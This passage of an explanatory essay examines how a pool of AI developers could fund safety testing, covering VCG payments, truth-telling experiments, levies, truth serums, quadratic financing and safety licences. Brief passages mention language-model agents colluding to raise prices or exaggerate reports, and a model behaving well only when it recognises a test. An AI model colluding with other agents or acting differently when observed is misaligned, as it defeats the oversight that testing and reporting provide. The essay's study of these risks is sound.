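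Adding members makes it harder for everyone to agree on a lie and makes A's payment reveal less about any one rival. But it also puts more members in C's position, able to exaggerate at no cost to themselves, and A would need to persuade only one of them.

Sealed reports protect members from suppliers, rivals and a dishonest operator, and they strengthen the pool's legal position. They also hide evidence of collusion, such as a developer whose reported values rise whenever a particular partner is the tester. The pool could let an outside auditor open a random sample of reports a year or two later, when the reported costs would be less useful to competitors. The auditor would need to be independent of the operator, because it would also check that the operator had used the reports members sent.

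## Whether participants report truthfully in practice

Even without colluding, a developer may send a false report, either because lying leaves it no worse off or because it doesn't see that the truth is its best choice. The proof that truth is a dominant strategy rules out neither possibility. It shows only weak dominance, which means that no other report can leave the developer better off than the truth, though many may leave it equally well off.

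Rothkopf illustrates the problem with a second-price auction. Bidder 1's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and bidder 2's any number from 5 to 10. When bidder 1's value is below 5, bidder 1 can't win against a truthful rival and loses nothing by staying away, even though its bid would have set the price bidder 2 pays.

| Average result | Bidder 1 always bids its value | Bidder 1 stays away when its value is below 5 |
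|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's profit | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Bidder 2's profit | 2.92 | 4.17 |
| Seller's revenue | 4.58 | 3.33 |

The seller loses more than a quarter of its revenue because of a choice that doesn't affect the bidder who makes it. The pool has the same problem when a developer that doesn't expect to win the testing job doesn't estimate what the job would cost.

Several misreports together can also block a worthwhile programme. In the main example, suppose A reports a cost of $12 million, and B and C both report that the tests are worth nothing to them. The operator cancels the programme, and would still cancel it if only one of the three switched to the truth. B could get it funded by exaggerating what the tests are worth to it, but would then pay $5 million for results worth $4 million. None of the three can gain by changing its report alone, so they could all keep misreporting,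 even though truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for each.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested Clarke's rule, also called the pivotal mechanism, in several laboratory experiments. The rule charges people for the loss they cause others by changing the group's decision. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) tried it with groups of five or ten people who each knew only their own value. They explained the rule and gave no further help. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful, according to *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Wakayama and colleagues, 2017). Attiyeh and colleagues could not explain the failure and no longer thought the mechanism worth considering for practical use.

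Mori and Kawagoe (2001) blamed untruthful bids on weak dominance. In any particular situation, some lies do as well as the truth, so people can't easily see that only the truth is always a best choice. When they explained only the rule, 16% of bids were truthful. The share rose to 47% when they added a table of the payoffs from every combination of reports.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) went further by showing people the payoff tables but not the rule behind them. 西條 and 大和 (Saijo and Yamato, 2007), two members of the same team, describe the design in *セキュア遂行*. Eighty people took part in four sessions, two in Tokyo and two at Purdue University in the United States. They played eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each time.

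In half of the sessions, the pairs used the pivotal mechanism to decide on a project that would cost one person 6 and give the other person 8, so the project should go ahead. Both people chose a dominant strategy in 90 of 180 pairs, and 30 pairs rejected the project.

These payoffs gave the pairs a reason to misreport. If both were truthful, the person who wanted the project paid 6 for overriding the other and kept 2, while the other lost 6. Together they were 4 worse off than with no project, because the payment went to the experimenter. In later rounds, about 90% of the pairs reached an outcome where neither person could gain by changing only their own report, but many of those reports were still untruthful. With experience, people seem to have learned to avoid costly reports more than to tell the truth.

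The other half of the sessions used a Groves mechanism to choose the size of a project. One person's ideal size was 12 and the other's was 17, and the mechanism picked the average of the two sizes they reported. Both people chose their dominant strategy in 146 of 180 pairs, or 81%. Apart from rounding, a person who misreported by k lost k²/2 whatever the other person reported, so almost every misreport reduced the person's payoff.

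This suggests that if the amount of testing can vary, a pool should ask developers how much to buy, not only whether to buy it. Under a similar rule for weeks of testing, a developer would lose 8 units by overstating its ideal length by four weeks, but only 0.5 by overstating it by one week. Homma and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by Paul Healy, in which groups of five chose the level of a shared good from a continuous range. VCG was the most efficient of the five rules Healy tested.

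For a yes-or-no decision, the operator could give each report a small chance of mattering. Suppose A's and B's reports are enough to fund the programme. With a probability of 5%, the operator could draw a random price between $0 and $10 million, and sell C the results at that price if C's reported value was higher. C's true value is $1 million, so reporting $7 million would now cost it about $90,000 on average. That would discourage C from exaggerating for no reason, but A could still pay C to exaggerate.

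Some misreports in the laboratory may be deliberate kindness. The 2022 version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* points out that one player could overreport and raise the partner's payoff from 21 to 23 without lowering their own. The partner could also give up 1 by underreporting, which would leave both players with 20. Companies are less likely to make that sacrifice for a rival, but C could tell the first kind of lie to help A.

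Untruthful reports don't necessarily make a mechanism worse than the alternatives. Homma and colleagues found that when people knew only their own values, the pivotal mechanism led to the right decision significantly more often than asking for contributions.

### Explaining the rule, or changing it

Telling people that the truth is best also helps. *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof* (Masuda, Sakai and colleagues, 2019) found that in an auction of several identical units, 20% of people were truthful without this advice and 47% with it. Developers would probably do better than people in an hour-long experiment, because they would be deciding how to spend millions of dollars and could hire an economist to check the payoffs. But they would have to believe the advice. A dishonest operator would give the same advice, so it should come from somebody they trust.

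Alternatively, the pool could use a rule that makes the best choice easier to see. Toshiji Kawagoe, who also ran the payoff-table experiment, explains a stricter standard in his survey *行動メカニズム・デザインに関する概説*, which the economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017. Under this standard, a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at the point where the truthful plan and any other plan first diverge, the worst result of the truthful plan is at least as good as the best result of the other.

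A sealed second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a bidder values an item at $10. If it bids $10, at worst it loses and gets nothing. If it bids $11, at best it wins at a low price, perhaps $8, and gains $2. Bidding $10 would also have won at $8, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 can see that it should stay until the price reaches $10, without thinking about what the others will do. If it leaves at $8, it gets nothing, and it can't do worse by staying until $10. Staying beyond $10 can't bring it a profit. Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that people behaved truthfully much more often in an ascending auction than in a sealed second-price auction.

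Once the pool has decided that the tests must run, it could choose a tester by having the operator announce a high price for the job and lower it until only one developer was willing to do the work. C would drop out at 15 and B at 13, so A would get the job for 13. B can see that it should stay while the price is above its cost and leave when the price falls below that cost.

Deciding whether to fund the tests is harder to simplify. If B and C have already reported values of 4 and 1, the operator can offer A 5 to run the tests, and A only has to check whether that plus its own value of 7 is more than its cost. But B and C have to report before A gets this offer. Suppose B's true value is 4. If B reports 4, the worst result is that the operator cancels the programme and B gets nothing. If B reports 6, the best result is that it gets the programme for free and gains 4. Reporting 4 is still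 safer, but B can't tell that just by comparing these two results.

川越 concluded in 2022 that no one had yet succeeded in designing mechanisms for people who don't follow their dominant strategies. Giving a small pool of developers a payoff table and independent advice would probably be more useful than designing a new mechanism.

### Experience from online advertising

As of 2007, Rothkopf knew of nobody who had used a general VCG process in commerce. But Varian and Harris (2014) reported in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook used VCG to sell advertising and that Google had adopted a version of it for adverts on other websites.

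Suppose a page has two advertising slots, which bring 100 and 60 clicks, and three advertisers bid $3, $2 and $1 per click. The highest bidder gets the first slot. If that bidder were absent, the second bidder would get 40 more clicks, worth $80, and the third would get 60 clicks, worth $60. The highest bidder therefore pays $140, or $1.40 per click.

Google considered VCG as early as 2002 but shelved it. Its existing auction was growing quickly and needed the engineers' attention, and VCG was harder to explain. Advertisers would also have had to raise their bids, because the old rule rewarded bidding below their true value. A new testing pool would have no old bidding habits to change, but it would still have to explain VCG to its members.

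By 2012, Google wanted to vary the number and size of adverts on a page. These layouts were difficult to price under the old auction, but VCG could handle them. A truthful bid also stays the same when the layout changes, because it depends only on what a click is worth to the advertiser. Google introduced a VCG-based auction late that year. Varian and Harris, who worked there, said it was not a "pure" Vickrey auction but seemed to be working well. They did not compare bids with advertisers' true values, so their account is evidence that a company can run the mechanism, but not that bidders tell the truth.

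Advertising also suits VCG much better than testing does. An advertiser can take part in thousands of small auctions, count the resulting sales and correct its bid within days. A developer might make only a few testing decisions a year, each worth millions of dollars, and may never learn what the results were worth. An advertising platform also collects and keeps the winners' payments, whereas the pool has to pay its tester and may run a deficit. Varian and Harris considered most of the known problems with VCG irrelevant to their auctions, but several of those problems, including collusion and budget limits, matter for the pool.

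### When AI agents prepare the reports

A developer might ask an AI agent to estimate the developer's costs and valuations and fill in the pool's form. The agent could check the payoff from every possible report, so it should be less likely than a person to miss the advantage of reporting truthfully. But the wording of its instructions might change what it reports.

Dongxin Guo (not the Guo who studied refunds) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) that VCG fails because an agent might prefer one outcome under one prompt and a different outcome under another. Guo's theorem states that when preferences change in this way, under any payment rule there is some combination of prompts for which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

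The proof contains a sign error. The agent should receive the others' total with the agent minus their total without it, but the proof subtracts this amount from the agent's payoff instead of adding it. In the main example, A would pay 5 for doing the tests instead of receiving 5, and would end up with 7 − 9 − 5 = −7. A would then lie to get the programme cancelled.

With the correct sign, the lie in Guo's proof would benefit the agent only if it led to an outcome with a higher sum of the agent's valuation under its actual prompt and the others' reported valuations. But the operator already picks the outcome with the highest sum when the agent is truthful. The ordinary proof therefore still holds for any valuation that is fixed when the agent reports, even if a different prompt would have produced a different valuation.

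Changing an agent's prompt can still make its report wrong. Suppose the programme is worth 4 to B, but B's agent reports 4 when B describes it as a security engineer and 0 when B tells it to cut spending. B's valuation hasn't changed, so B still does best if the agent reports 4. If the agent reports 0, the operator cancels the programme and B loses its payoff of 3. B therefore has a good reason to try several prompts and have a person approve the final figure. If B has no valuation of its own and accepts whatever the agent reports, B first has to decide what the results are worth to it, because no payment rule can determine that.

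Guo's measurements suggest that prompts were a fairly small part of the problem even for older models. GPT-4 had an estimated error rate of 15.7% across 500 instances of strategic games, and prompts that reversed its preferences accounted for 1.9 percentage points of that. The figures for Claude 3 Opus were 12.7% and 1.5 points. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The games also didn't involve estimating testing costs or filling in VCG reports. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for AI agents because they require less looking ahead. For the funding decision, however, the pool would face the same difficulty with AI agents as it does with people.

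A capable agent may also find lies that help its employer over time. Guo cites research in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. If the developers' agents had to maximise profits over many rounds, they might learn to exaggerate for one another's benefit. An auditor could find an order to exaggerate by reading the agents' instructions, but the instructions would not reveal an arrangement the agents had worked out themselves.

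## Other ways to set contributions and learn about risk

VCG payments, the expected-externality mechanism and two-stage Groves payments all require each developer to report how much the tests are worth to it. A pool could instead ask for something easier to check, or not ask for a valuation at all.

### A levy by revenue or computing power

The simplest alternative is a levy, a charge based on something an accountant can verify, such as revenue. Suppose the tests cost 9 (in millions of dollars, as before), and A, B and C earn 30%, 20% and 50% of the group's revenue. Under a levy proportional to revenue, they would pay 2.7, 1.8 and 4.5, so the pool breaks even. No developer can lower its bill by understating what the tests are worth to it, because the levy doesn't depend on that value. A developer might still lower its bill by booking some of its revenue through a company outside the pool.

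The levy raises 9 whether the tests are worth 12 or 6 to the members, so someone has to decide separately which tests to fund. C pays 4.5 for results worth 1 to it, so the law would have to make the levy compulsory.

A levy on computing power would match the danger more closely if bigger training runs produce more dangerous models. But it would reward a developer only for using less computing, not for taking more care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes the same flaw in the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government accident cover. The fee was the plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier, so an operator could reduce it by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. In a January 2026 essay, Trout sees some merit in crude charges because, although insurance premiums based only on a company's size or sales give it no reason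 to take precautions, they do make rapid growth more expensive.

### Evaluators that developers don't choose

The levy could pay for evaluators that a common body assigns to each developer. Most American proposals let developers choose their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, and Connecticut has set up a pilot scheme with up to five such verifiers.

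Weil (2026), a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that such verifiers will be lenient. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient, but it would need the expertise to second-guess the verifiers' judgments, and the reason for using private verifiers was that it lacked that expertise.

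An assigned evaluator can't lose a client by writing a critical report, but it also loses nothing by being careless, and it may want to please whoever runs the fund. Weil therefore prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. Car insurers profit from accurate ratings, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

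Insurance has limits too. Weil accepts that if a catastrophe would cost more than an insurer could pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Insurers are also excluding AI damage from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests covering the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens.

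Weil suggests that, for the largest harms, every frontier developer should pay part of the damages when any one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do. Developer B would then have a reason to care whether anyone had properly tested developer A's model.

### Paying experts for surprisingly common answers

Trout's 2024 proposal keeps the levy but ties it to estimates of risk. The government would run a compulsory programme to cover disasters too large for insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that passed a threshold of "effective compute" (the amount of calculation, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms). A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey would provide estimates of how likely they were for models of different sizes. The fee scale would stay fixed between surveys.

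Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also have to take part before training a new frontier model. Developers could say how much risk their secret findings implied without revealing the findings.

Nobody can check most of these answers, so Trout would reward them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Part of the reward is for accurate predictions. The rest depends on the answer's information score:

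information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half of the respondents give an answer that they predicted only 25% would give. That answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. If they had predicted 75%, it would score −0.41.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose a large group of experts is asked whether a hazard is common or rare. Both are equally likely at first, and each expert has private evidence that is right 80% of the time. An expert whose evidence points to "common" expects 68% of the others to answer "common", and one whose evidence points to "rare" expects 32% to do so. If the hazard is common, 80% answer "common", which is more than either kind of expert predicted, so "common" scores 0.31 and "rare" scores −0.62. If the hazard is rare, the scores swap.

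An expert with evidence for "common" expects a payoff of 0.13 from answering honestly and −0.43 from lying. This holds only if the other experts answer honestly, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

### Developers that pay the fee

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate could reduce their fees. Trout's first reply is to make the rewards much larger. In the example, honesty is worth 0.56 points, so if a lie saved a developer 1 in fees, each point would have to pay at least 1.8. If the evidence were right only 60% of the time, each point would have to pay about 13. Stakes this large would also deter independent experts, since an honest answer can lose money, so the government would probably have to raise the stakes for developers only.

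The second reply is to ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, which removes its reason to understate the risk. Developers could still agree to understate the risk to lower everyone's fees, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. The chance to raise competitors' fees also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk, which the rewards would have to outweigh too.

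Trout expects the independent experts to outnumber the developers by enough that everyone can count on most answers being honest. Trout's proposal would also impose heavy fines for collusion, give whistleblowers modest rewards, and ban respondents from running their own polls of experts just before the survey. Such polls are a danger because the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how others answer, a finding by Prelec that *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes. Banning private polls may not be enough, because researchers already publish large surveys of AI experts, including one that Trout cites.

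Prelec's theorem requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and whose evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Three developers are too few for the original method, though later versions work with two or three people. Honesty also isn't the only equilibrium, because the scores would be the same if every expert swapped "common" and "rare" in their answers.

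The evidence from experiments is thin. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that governments and businesses should not use them yet. Most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum simply told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. This worked well in one experiment, where people gave 44% of their earnings to charity when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. When people were told that honesty would earn them the most, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Developers would be more likely than these participants to check whether that claim was true.

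In a test of a related method, which rewarded people for matching one another's reports, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People who received a flat fee were more honest.

Trout has since turned to insurance, including the industry mutual discussed earlier. One option in the December 2025 paper is a mandate that would encourage such an insurer and stop companies from relying on subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

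### Matching what developers give to research

In the 2024 proposal, some of the fees would go back to the industry as funding for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would top up each project by quadratic financing, a rule from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If the contributions are c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

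F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Three contributions of 1 therefore fund a project of 9, with 6 coming from the government. A single contribution of 3 gets no top-up.

Suppose a project with funding F is worth 2√F to each of three developers. Without a top-up, they stop contributing once the project has 1, because another dollar would bring the developer that gave it less than a dollar. The best funding level for the group is 9. With the top-up, each developer contributes 1 and the project gets 9.

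A developer increases its contribution until its gain from one more dollar of funding equals its share of the sum of the square roots of all contributions. These shares add up to 1, so the last dollar of funding is worth one dollar to the group. Contributions reveal how much developers value the project, though a developer's best contribution usually depends on what the others give. Buterin and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that people know one another's preferences, but they don't think this matters much.

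The rule suits research where each extra dollar buys a little more. It is less suited to a test programme that costs 9, because spending 8 might produce nothing useful.

The top-up also needs outside money, as *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) notes in its study of the rule's use on the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin. If the three developers had to split the top-up equally and took this into account, each would contribute only 0.36 and the project would get 3.24.

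Collusion and false names are bigger problems. A developer that gives 9 to its own project under one name gets 9 back, but if it splits the 9 equally among three names, the project gets 27.

Two developers can get a similar result by funding each other's projects. If A and B each put 1 into their own project and 1 into the other's, both projects get 4, so each developer spends 2 and receives 4. If B breaks the deal and puts 2 into its own project, that project gets 5.83 and A's gets only 1. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that the temptation to do this makes a two-party deal fragile. But in larger groups the deal can stay profitable even if some members break it, and developers that meet every year could punish one that cheats.

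The government could pay only part of the top-up. At half the usual rate, the developer with three names would get 18 instead of 27, which is still twice what it spent.

### Auctions and licences for safe models

Regulators could also reward developers for how their models perform on tests, without relying on the developers' reports. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers submit models to a regulator, which bans any model below a minimum safety score. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an all-pay auction, because the losers can't recover what they spent on safety.

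With only a minimum score, developers would spend just enough to pass. The premium gives them a reason to spend more. If developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 10, then in equilibrium one that values it at 6 has a 60% chance of winning and spends 1.8 more than the minimum requires, though spending that amount is not a dominant strategy.

In simulations, the scheme raised spending on safety by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with requiring only a minimum score. Bornstein and colleagues drew the developers' values from two standard probability distributions, so these figures don't predict what real companies would do. The scheme also assumes that safety can be measured on a single scale, that spending more always improves the score, and that the regulator and developers test on similar data.

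The main difficulty for a testing pool is that the regulator must already have good tests. A prize for beating a rival also gives developers a reason to keep useful safety findings to themselves.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a different reward. A developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that sets how much it may earn for each test result. Suppose the fee is 15, the licence allows earnings of 250 if the model passes, and an unsafe model passes at most 6% of the time. The developer of an unsafe model then expects to earn at most 15, which is no more than the fee, so it gains nothing by entering. If a safe model passes 90% of the time, its developer expects to earn 225. Each developer's choice reveals what it knows about its own model, whatever its rivals do.

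Singh and colleagues proved that the regulator can separate compliant from non-compliant developers in this way only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing models must also fail. Setting a separate minimum for each test often breaks this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 60 on both hacking and biological safety. One model scores 90 and 50, and another scores 50 and 90, so both fail. But a developer that sends each user's request to one of them at random averages 70 on both tests and passes. The regulator could ban every such mixture, but this would shut out some safe models. It could instead set a threshold for a weighted average, but then a model could make up for a low score on one test with a high score on the other.

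Developers must also know how their models are likely to perform and care only about expected profit. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could be licensed when it shouldn't be.

### A hybrid for the testing pool

These rules ask for different things and give different reasons for honesty:

| Rule | What the operator or regulator learns from | Who pays | Reason for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
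| Levy | Revenue or computing power | All developers | Auditors can check the figures |
| Assigned evaluators | Evaluators' findings | A common fund | A critical report loses no clients |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Answers and predictions of others' answers | In Trout's plan, the government programme | Honesty pays on average if the others are honest |
| Quadratic financing | Contributions | Contributors and an outside fund | Contributors spend their own money |
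| Safety auction | Test scores | Developers, with a premium from the regulator | Safer models are more likely to win the premium |
| Licences | The choice of licence and test results | Developers | Unsafe models don't earn back the fee |

A pool could combine some of them. The design below is an inference from the strengths and weaknesses of these proposals, and none of them contains or tests it:

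1. A compulsory levy, set before anyone bids, provides the budget.
2. The operator chooses the tests, using estimates of risk that it collects separately.
3. Developers and outside evaluators bid to carry out the tests. The lowest bidder gets the job and receives the second-lowest bid.

In the main example, suppose the levy raises 15. A wins and receives 13, which leaves 2 for checking the quality of its work. B's levy does not depend on its bid, as a share of A's fee would, provided the operator never refunds unspent money to members. An outside evaluator that bid 10 would reduce A's payment to 10. If several tests shared equipment or staff, the operator would need VCG payments for whole packages of work.

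For hazards that a test can reveal within months, the operator could ask experts and developers to forecast the results and pay them for accuracy. Each forecaster's penalty could be a fixed stake multiplied by the square of the forecast's error. With a stake of $1 million, someone who believed that a model had a 70% chance of failing but said 40% would lose an extra $90,000 on average. Lehmann notes that rules like this make honesty a dominant strategy for risk-neutral people, even if the operator checks only some of the forecasts.

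This works only if forecasters have no other stake in the answer. A developer's forecast shouldn't affect its own levy or which tests its model has to take, and nobody should forecast results they will produce themselves.

The operator needs a different method for catastrophes, because a reward that arrives after a global disaster is worth little. Someone who expects to be paid only if there is no disaster has a reason to report a risk of zero. The evidence for truth serums is weak, so the operator would probably do better to pay independent experts a flat fee for their estimates.

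Under the hybrid, developers no longer have to know or reveal what the tests are worth to them, and a developer's limited assets can't make the pool undervalue a test. But the hybrid no longer guarantees an efficient choice, because the operator could spend the levy on tests worth less than they cost. The operator must therefore be competent and independent of the companies that fund it.

The bids still depend on most of the assumptions about costs. Bidders must have a good estimate of their own average cost, learn nothing about it from the other bids, and care only about average profit. The operator must be able to tell good work from bad. Bidders must also act alone and not worry that a truthful bid will hurt them later.

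The budget must also cover the second-lowest bid. Suppose the operator would pay no more than 12 and A did not bid. B's true cost is 13, but the results are worth 4 to it. If B bid honestly, the operator would cancel the tests, so B would do better to bid 12, run them and gain 3 (12 + 4 − 13).
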